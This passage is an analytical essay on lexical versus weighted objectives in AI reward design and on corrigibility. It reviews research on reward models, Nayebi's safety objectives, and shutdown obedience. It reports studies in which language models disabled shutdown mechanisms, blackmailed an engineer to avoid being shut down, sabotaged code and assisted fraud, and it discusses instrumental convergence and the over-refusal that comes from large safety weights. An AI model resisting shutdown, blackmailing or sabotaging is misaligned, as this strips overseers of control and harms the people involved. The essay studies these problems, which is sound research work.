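Ordering to a higher end fits a reward function better. The student who earns money only to study ranks days by s × min(1, m/3), which is not a weighted sum because it multiplies study by money. But if the student earns first and studies afterwards, and the state records the money earned, the programmer can give each hour of study a reward of min(1, m/3), and the rewards add up to the student's formula. The theorem covers rules that depend only on the average total of each good, so it does not apply to the student's reward, which depends on how the goods combine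 on each day.

### Making one policy the best

A single reward can do more if it only has to make the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that this is possible for any deterministic, stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that when the environment is finite and future rewards are discounted, at least one such policy is lexically best. So in each such environment, some single reward makes a lexically best policy optimal.

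This has limited use, because the programmer must already know the policy that training was supposed to find. Skalse and Abate also point out that training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well. A reward of −1 for every departure does not, since it penalises a wasted coin as heavily as a wasted day of study.

Some tasks fail even the weaker test. No step-by-step reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A step-by-step reward also can't express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two. David Abel and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no suitable reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a task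 has one and construct it if it does.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton later defended a related claim, that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and observed that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a general theory of intelligence needs several rewards. Both sides can accept that one number is enough for a weighted ranking, so they disagree about other kinds of goals.

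In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis fits. They describe a goal as a preference between gambles over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. A step-by-step reward can represent the goal if and only if the preference meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and one more. The extra condition is that adding the same first step to two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on the step, but must not reverse it. The goal "always go in the same direction" violates this condition, because the first step determines whether going left or going right is better afterward.

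An agent with a perfect memory does not need the extra condition, because each step's reward can be the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. Memory does not help with lexical priority, though, because a lexical ranker violates continuity, one of the original four conditions.

Limits on averages also violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest policy that causes at most two accidents a year on average. It ranks a fast policy that averages three accidents below a slow policy that averages one. If it mixes each policy half and half with a very slow policy that causes no accidents, the averages fall to 1.5 and 0.5. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one containing the fast policy now ranks higher. Mixing both policies with the same third policy has reversed the company's preference.

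Completeness excludes goals that involve incomparable goods. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode a goal only if it involves neither incomparability nor incommensurability. New natural law theorists hold that the basic goods are both incomparable and incommensurable, so on their view no reward function could represent what those goods are worth.

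Shakerinava and colleagues later dropped continuity and kept the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, along with a condition that past events do not affect preferences about the future. Each step then yields a list of rewards, and the agent compares expected totals in order, as in Hausner's construction. They also prove that two rewards per step are enough when every gamble that risks a particular catastrophe is worse than every gamble that doesn't, as it was for the investor who wanted above all to avoid ruin.

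Shakerinava and colleagues compare methods for planning a route to a target past an unsafe area. If the planner adds a penalty for unsafe ground to the length of the route, the best route in their example cuts through the area to save distance. A lexical planner and a planner with an absolute ban on unsafe ground both go around it. They acknowledge that goals that must never be traded off could be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

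### Learning a score from pairwise judgments

Programmers can rarely write a formula for a helpful answer, so they train a network, called a reward model, to score answers. People or another AI system compare answers in pairs and choose the better one, and training adjusts the network until differences in score predict those choices.

The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a judge will choose the higher-scoring answer. A lead of two points gives 88 percent, and a lead of three gives 95 percent. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

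Giving each answer one score produces a complete ranking even if the judges do not have one. A judge who finds two answers incomparable and picks at random leaves the same record as a judge who finds them equally good. The small-improvement test from the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist is little help here, because under the formula a small improvement shifts choices only slightly, and we would need a great many judgments to detect the shift.

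Lexical priority is also hard to distinguish from a very large weight. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *SPA* that when scores for harmlessness and helpfulness are bounded, a large enough weight on harmlessness produces the same ranking as giving harmlessness lexical priority. If both scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, a weight of 10 is enough.

Any finite set of comparisons has a smallest nonzero difference in harmlessness, so some finite weight on harmlessness fits every judgment of a perfectly lexical judge. The weighted and lexical rules then produce different rankings only on new cases. For example, if the weight is 10 and the network can output fractional scores, a gap of 0.05 in harmlessness adds only half a point to the total, and one extra point of helpfulness outweighs it.

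Human judgments also vary by chance. A judge who chooses the less safe answer 0.3 percent of the time would still choose the safer one in all of 1,000 comparisons about one time in twenty. If a judge never makes exceptions, no finite weight in the formula fits the choices best, because a wider gap in scores always predicts them slightly better. The weight the network learns then depends partly on when training stops.

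### Training in a priority order

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two kinds of algorithm meant to build lexical priority into the training method. One kind learns a separate value function for each reward. In each state it keeps the actions whose value on the higher reward is within a small tolerance of the best, then chooses among them by the lower reward. The paper proves that this method finds a lexically best policy in finite environments if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Programmers generally can't know that difference in advance.

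The other kind improves the policy directly. It uses a weighted sum of the objectives and changes the weights during training so that performance on the higher reward does not fall below the level already reached. This can lead to a lexically best policy, even though no fixed weights express a lexical ranking.

Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms in three simulated environments, running each algorithm ten times in each environment. The algorithms had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second.

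- In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cost was for leaving a safe region. A version with separate value functions learned a fairly safe policy and earned about as much reward as standard algorithms that ignored safety.

- In a grid with unsafe squares, a random push moved the agent one time in ten. The same version was the safest of all, but it earned no reward. The versions with changing weights were about as safe as most of the other algorithms and earned the most reward.

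- In a simulation of driving through a busy intersection, every algorithm incurred about the same cost as an agent acting at random. The lexical algorithms improved their reward instead.

The grid result may be another case in which tiny risks determine every choice, since an agent that might be pushed onto an unsafe square at any time has a reason to stay away from the goal. The algorithms aim only to end with a safe policy and do not guarantee safety during training.

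Huang and colleagues' method, Self-Priority Alignment, aims to make a language model harmless first and helpful second, without human judgments. They started with 300 prompts from each of two safety datasets, SafeRLHF and WildGuard. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then wrote an improved answer. Huang and colleagues kept a prompt only if the improved answer beat all the earlier ones on both scores. They then trained the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one was more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful.

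On 500 test prompts from SafeRLHF, GPT-4o's scores for Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 9.62 to 9.90 for harmlessness and from 5.23 to 7.14 for helpfulness. Improvement in both is only weak evidence that the model learned a priority.

An improved answer that scores higher than the others on both helpfulness and harmlessness is better under any positive weights, so pairs that include it do not show the model what to do when the two goals conflict. Pairs of earlier answers can show this, but the training method gives more influence to pairs whose total scores differ more. If one answer is three points more harmless and three points less helpful than another, their totals are equal and the pair has no influence.

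The results on WildGuard do not follow a lexical order either. The method scored 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness. When Huang and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, it scored 9.79 and 3.20, which is better if harmlessness has lexical priority. They could reply that they define priority alignment as reaching a threshold of harmlessness before improving helpfulness. Their overall comparison with other methods uses weighted averages, in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. Their method scores higher than Self-Criticism at all three weights, but by the same figures Self-Criticism would score higher if harmlessness counted only twice as much.

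### Checklists as rewards

Many recent training methods score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks one at a time. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a function reduces the passes and failures to one number, using weights where the criteria have them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) that answers passing different criteria can then receive the same reward.

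*V-Rubrics* (2026) adds a veto to the weighted sum. If an answer commits one of the listed errors, it loses all credit for its final answer and for the other criteria. This resembles Aquinas's practice of removing sinful options before ranking the rest, but training maximises average reward, so higher scores on other answers can outweigh occasional vetoes. A way of answering that triggers the veto 5 percent of the time and otherwise scores 1 averages 0.95, which beats one that never triggers it and always scores 0.9.

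*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes training a small language model to write research proposals with what it calls lexicographic rewards. A judge model marks each proposal on nine checks. Five are primary, such as whether the plan is feasible and whether the method can test the claim. The four secondary checks cover layout, writing, innovation and length. According to the printed formula, a proposal that passes at least four primary checks receives one point for each primary check it passes. Any other proposal receives one point for each check it passes, primary or secondary.

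A proposal that passes all five primary checks therefore receives 5 points. One that fails two of them but passes all four secondary checks receives 3 + 4 = 7. Correcting one of the two failures would lower its reward to 4. The formula is not lexical, and it can penalise progress on the primary checks, which are supposed to come first.

Scoring five points for each primary check and one for each secondary check would have ranked the proposals lexically, because all four secondary checks together are worth less than one primary check.

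*EvoIdeator* attributes the trained model's weaker results on innovation and length to the priority of scientific rigour, but the printed formula makes this doubtful. Even after revision, the trained model's test proposals passed an average of only about 3.2 of the five primary checks. If proposals during training were similar, most of them passed fewer than four, and the formula gave all nine checks equal weight.

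## Which structure suits an artificial agent's objectives

Programmers who have given an agent the wrong objectives will want to stop it and change its objectives. The agent may have a reason to resist, since with new objectives it will usually achieve less of what it aims at now. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposed in 2014 that researchers look for ways to make AIs "corrigible", meaning that they reliably help their programmers to correct them. Much of the argument about how to structure an agent's objectives concerns this aim, and the difficulty is to make an agent that accepts correction and is still useful.

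### Adding everything up

A weighted sum is the simplest design. Standard training methods maximise a single number, so a programmer only has to score each objective, choose the weights and add the weighted scores. Every objective affects the total, and a small risk has a small effect.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a high score on one objective can hide a critical failure on another. Suppose a model's answers are scored from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for safety, with equal weights. Working attack code that scores 10 for helpfulness and 2 for safety totals 12, which beats a refusal that scores 0 and 10 for a total of 10. Doubling the weight on safety reverses the order, giving the code 14 and the refusal 20. But the programmer has to guess in advance how helpful a dangerous answer could ever seem, and a very large weight will make the model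 refuse legitimate requests that carry a slight risk.

Bao and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse a system's weaknesses. The best response may be to ask what the expert has permission to test, but a score that rewards complete answers penalises asking. They gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting objectives, disagreement between people or missing information. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses dealt with the difficulty properly, and 27.2 percent did so at least in part. This is evidence that models often miss such difficulties, but weak evidence against weighted rewards, because the test included no models trained another way for comparison. Bao and colleagues recommend lexical methods or firm constraints where some priorities are absolute. They would treat patients' privacy this way when a hospital manager wants a quick briefing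 about a suspected data leak.

A sum also goes wrong if it includes both an end and the means to it. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that adding up instrumental values gives no meaningful total, because it may count the same value twice. If a delivery robot earns points for charging its battery and for delivering parcels, the charge counts once by itself and again through the delivery it makes possible. The programmer therefore has to work out which goods are final before choosing weights.

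A single ranking can also make an agent less likely to consult people. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who finds two answers incomparable. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow without being irrational, but a robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the change as a mistake. In their model, if that robot is also certain of her preferences, it always acts without consulting her. If she can instead reply that neither answer is better, no alternative is better for the robot than deferring to her.

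### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to guarantee corrigibility by putting four safety objectives above the agent's task. The setting is a game in which an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person either approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant's objective has five parts, in order of priority:

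1. Deference earns +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.

2. Switch access carries a penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works.

3. Truthfulness earns +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.

4. Low impact carries a penalty for changing how far a range of other goals remain achievable.

5. The task earns a reward that measures ordinary usefulness and stays within fixed limits.

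The combination is a weighted sum with conditions on the gaps between the weights, though Nayebi calls it lexicographic. Suppose the task reward runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest possible penalty for impact is 0.1. The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet the conditions. The task can change the total by at most 2 points, while the smallest impact lowers it by 2.1. Acting without approval lowers the total by 68 points, and the assistant could gain at most 67 in return from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined.

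Nayebi proves that, with such weights, every optimal assistant in the one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes its impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. The result holds however poor the person's judgment is, but it does not ensure that the assistant does any good. A person who approves everything will approve harmful actions too, so Nayebi must also assume that the person switches the assistant off whenever its action would do more harm than stopping.

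The proof depends on impact coming in discrete steps. If an action could have an impact of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.21 points, and a gain on the task could outweigh it. The weights also don't put all five parts in strict order. In this example, the penalty is 44 points for a lie but only 23 for destroying all access to the switch, so an assistant that had to choose between them would destroy the access. The assistant never faces that choice in the game, because waiting leaves the switch alone.

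Nayebi also proves that no ordinary single reward can guarantee corrigibility across a class of environments that includes opportunities to tamper with the reward. But the assistant adds the five parts into a single number too, so any protection must come from what the parts measure and how large their weights are, not from keeping them separate.

A real assistant would have to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure is then at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores and in the assistant's planning. The theorem requires the error in the total to be small for every possible course of events, whereas training usually makes errors small only on average. Larger weights widen the safety margins, but they also magnify errors in the scores they multiply.

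The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because an assistant might break a rule now to gain later rewards. The choice of weights can prevent this only if the discount factor is below one half, or lower still if small impacts are possible. If the smallest penalty is 0.1, the discount factor must be below 0.05, so that a reward one step away counts for less than a twentieth of its value. Nayebi suggests capping the rewards when the discount factor is higher. The upper limit on the chance of failure also rises with each round. With a discount factor of 0.3, the limit for five rounds is about 176 times the limit for one.

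### Why obeying a shutdown order might need strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and others gave language models tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though developers usually intend the standing instructions there to take precedence over a user's requests.

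Benavoli and colleagues want a robot that never blocks a shutdown its user orders and never causes one she did not order. Its preferences between tasks should stay the same whether or not she orders a shutdown. They prove that under these conditions the robot's utility is the value of its tasks plus a bonus for obeying the order. The bonus has to be larger than anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying.

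Suppose each task is worth up to 4 points and the bonus for obedience is 10. The robot obeys if disobedience would let it finish two more tasks, because they are worth at most 8. It disobeys if it could finish three more tasks worth 4 points each, because they total 12. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would remove this problem, but every obedient plan would then have the same infinite total, so the robot could not choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend giving obedience lexical priority over the tasks.

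This argument rules out adding a fixed bonus for obedience to an unlimited sum, but not every utility function. Obedience has only two levels here, so the robot could add 1 for obedience and count the total value of its tasks, t, as t/(t + 1), which never reaches 1. If the robot knows each plan's outcome, it will then never disobey, however many tasks are at stake.

The difference appears under risk. With this formula, raising the value of the tasks from 9 to 99 adds 0.09 to the total, so the robot would accept up to a 9 percent risk of disobeying to achieve that increase. It would refuse every such risk only under a strict lexical rule. The case for strict priority therefore depends on how the robot should treat small risks, which is where lexical priority causes the most trouble.

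### When almost every act affects the top objective

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else may have to refuse when its user asks it to take the car and fetch a coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown order is easier to rank first, because its meaning is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences. When an autopilot shuts down, for example, a qualified pilot can take over.

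Whether lexical priority works for an artificial agent depends on its top objective. If a robot's first priority is to obey any shutdown order it receives, carrying a parcel upstairs and leaving it in the hall are equally obedient, so the robot can choose between them according to its task. If its first priority is instead to maximise the chance that an order gets through, it will stay beside the router, because the wireless signal may be slightly weaker upstairs.

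The difference resembles the one between never committing a sin and minimising the amount of sin in the world. Aquinas's prohibitions are of the first kind, so they leave a person free to do most things. But a rule that only requires a robot to obey the orders it receives gives it no reason to keep its receiver working, and it could let the receiver's battery run down. Nayebi's penalty for changes to the switch gives it a reason, but makes the top of the hierarchy sensitive to small effects again.

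Nayebi's assistant can tolerate some of these effects because its priorities are weights. Outside the game, an approved action might reduce the chance that the switch works by one in a thousand. With the weights above, this would lower the assistant's score by 0.023 points, which a modest gain on the task would offset. An assistant with strict priorities would refuse the action if any alternative left the switch even slightly more likely to work. In the grid experiment by Skalse and colleagues, the version with separate value functions behaved much like this. It was the safest version and earned nothing.

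A weighted sum has no difficulty with slight effects, but it sets no fixed limit on the loss an agent will accept. An assistant that accepts a loss of one in a thousand for a modest gain will accept a loss of one in ten for a larger gain, if the task offers one. Nayebi prevents the worst cases by limiting the task reward. A programmer could also have the agent treat changes below some threshold as zero. To avoid circular preferences, the agent would then have to compare every option with the best one available. But many small changes could add up to a large one without the agent counting any of them.

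### Instrumental goals and the wider plan

An agent might need fewer explicit limits if it pursued its goals for the sake of a wider one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. The kitchen has no cocoa, so buying some becomes an instrumental goal. While pursuing it, the baker takes care not to break the eggs or ruin the oven, because the cake needs them too. The wider plan therefore limits how the baker pursues each part of it.

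In Wentworth and Lorell's second example, the same cake is one order among many, and the chef cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he has reason to save ingredients and look after all the tools. Other chefs are working on other dishes, so he also has reason to put the eggs where those chefs will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this chef is predictable, open about what he is doing and careful not to get in the way, which is much of what people want from a corrigible AI.

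Their argument responds to a long-standing worry called instrumental convergence, an idea that *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* credits to Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012). Some things, such as resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals all have reasons to seek them. Benavoli and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent can therefore compete with people for money or fight to survive without valuing money or survival in itself.

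Wentworth and Lorell accept that every chef needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake might seize them all, but a chef who cares about the restaurant keeps them available for everyone. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an AI could go further and have no final goal. It would avoid interfering with the things most plans need, and so would stay out of the way of most people's plans, whatever those were.

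In a comment on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, the AI safety researcher Max Harms (Raelifin) argues that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, and that two agents who know they want the same thing will coordinate whether or not their goals are instrumental. He predicts that an agent pursuing only generally useful things would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The answer in the discussion is that the agent would have to respect the constraints that most plans share, so it could build batteries only if doing so interfered with nobody's plans and left the batteries available to others.

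The first part of this objection seems right. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the chef might happily ruin the day of a taxi driver in another city. The chef's restraint covers what the restaurant needs, so it protects people in general only if the wider plan includes them. Without a shared end, someone has to specify whose plans the agent must leave room for, and the constraints then restrain the agent as the shared end restrained the chef.

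Another commenter suggests that an agent could coordinate its many subgoals by giving everything an internal price, including a ton of iron ore or an hour of a robot's time. Under some common assumptions in economics, such prices exist for the best use of scarce resources. So goods ordered to a higher end can still have exchange rates. An hour of oven time may be worth two hours of a chef's time because of what each adds to the restaurant's success, and the rate would change if the restaurant started selling salads.

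### An end without a limit

In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a chef, the restaurant's needs determine how many eggs to use. This illustrates the Thomist principle that an end sets the measure of its means. The principle limits only the means, however, and Aquinas says that people seek the end itself without limit. So if an agent's highest end is a quantity that can always increase, the principle gives the agent no reason to stop increasing it.

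Suppose a company tells an AI to produce as many paperclips as possible. Because steel is only a means to making paperclips, the AI will stop buying it when its factories have enough. It will then build more factories to make more paperclips. The right amount of land, electricity and steel is whatever production requires, but production can always expand, so the total demand for resources has no limit. Instrumental convergence is therefore compatible with perfect Thomist order among the means.

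Limiting the quantity of the highest good isn't enough to prevent this, because an agent that wants exactly one cake can still make getting it more certain. A second oven might raise the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent, and a guard on the door might raise it further. If nothing else matters to the agent, every increase is worth the resources it takes.

Aquinas's unlimited end does not have these consequences, because loving God more does not use up anything that other people need and, on his account, also leads a person to love them. Aquinas's physician can safely seek health without limit because the patient has other ends and can refuse further treatment for their sake.

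An AI's task could serve someone else's plan, as bridle-making serves riding. A corrigible AI would treat its task as an end that people may limit or withdraw for reasons of their own. To do this reliably, it would need a stronger motive to accept their limits than to pursue the task.

Harms proposes making corrigibility that motive, and the AI's only final goal. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Wilbin reports Harms's view that other approaches treat corrigibility as a constraint on goals such as making the world good, which then give the AI reasons to resist shutdown. If corrigibility is the only goal, the AI has no competing reasons. At the time, nobody had built a benchmark for the idea or trained a model on it. The proposal also puts at the top of the hierarchy an end with no obvious limit. An agent might always become a little easier to correct, so one that tried to maximise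 corrigibility might never finish any work. The programmers would have to define corrigibility so that it includes doing the task people want.

Subordinate ends could supply another kind of limit if an agent valued people's plans in themselves, and not only as means to its main objective. Its programmers would then have to specify how much of the main objective it should give up for those plans, which the order of ends does not determine.

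### What models' choices reveal about their ends

Programmers do not write out a language model's goals, so researchers have tried to infer them from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes.

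"Utility Engineering" uses the same method to estimate exchange rates between goods. It assumes that N units of a good have utility a ln N + b, where a and b are constants for each good. If two goods both have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten units of the good with the lower b are worth one unit of the other at any quantity, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, and that the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

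The curves often fitted the choices well, but they cannot show a lexical priority. The logarithm of N grows without limit, so when a is positive, enough of any good matches any given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assumed a weighted ranking when they chose this formula.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that such rates depend heavily on what a model is doing. They asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no particular task. The median exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into about 25 to one or four to one. The broad order between categories of outcomes mostly stayed the same. The results therefore support a rough ranking more than precise weights, which is close to how Koons and Chang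 describe human comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to an end. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, and one starting point leads to the good ending 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Someone who cares only about the endings should value the starting points at 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.

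This is the best evidence in the study for an ordering of means to ends, but it concerns only simple instruments. A good fit suggests that the starting points had little worth apart from their endings, but it doesn't show whether a model pursues any of its final goods for the sake of another. A model might also give these answers without pursuing the endings itself, because it learned from human writing that people prefer starting points with better prospects.

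If a model wanted an outcome, we might expect it to work harder when its work could bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first estimated each model's utilities, which predicted 94 percent of further choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Some prompts named an outcome the model had ranked high, and others named one it had ranked low.

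Judges who did not know which prompt the model had received preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better, since they produced the preferred work 76.8 percent of the time when asked directly for effort. Their work was somewhat worse when the prize was a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes do not show that the outcomes motivate a model. On this evidence, the rankings show what a model will say it prefers, but not that it does anything else for the sake of what it prefers.

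Choices of task seem to matter more. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Most models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgments, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues note that training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so a model's preferences need not match the objectives its developers trained it on.

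### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers can also try to shape a model's ends directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could achieve a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22 percent of the time, averaged across three such tests.

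They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar cases in which an assistant did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. They then produced new responses to such cases, in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and training on a larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), reduced it to about 1 percent.

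Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations worked equally well, although the user faced the ethical dilemmas, not the AI. The assistant gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. It was crucial that Claude rewrote each response as a final step to fit the constitution better, because without this step the model still behaved badly 19 percent of the time.

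In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. None of these methods makes models safe in every situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

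The success of training on reasons fits the idea of ordering to a higher end. To adapt a bridle to a different horse, someone has to know what riders need, not only what shape the bridle should have. Similarly, a model that has learned why blackmail is wrong might recognise what is wrong with framing a colleague. But the responses that included reasons may also have been better in other ways, since the instructions that produced them changed more than the explanations. The reasons were also explanations addressed to the user, and a model can learn to give good explanations without acting on them.

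Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues can tell whether a model values one good for the sake of another. A model that is honest for the sake of the people it helps could give the same answers as one that values honesty and helpfulness separately, just as the two violinists have the same utility function.

Researchers could test for the difference more directly in a model than in a person. They could train one copy of a model to care less about helping people, leave another copy unchanged, and compare how honest the two were. If the trained copy were less honest, this would be some evidence that honesty depended on caring about helping people. The training might instead have damaged honesty by accident, so they would also need a third copy trained to care less about something unrelated, such as tidy formatting.
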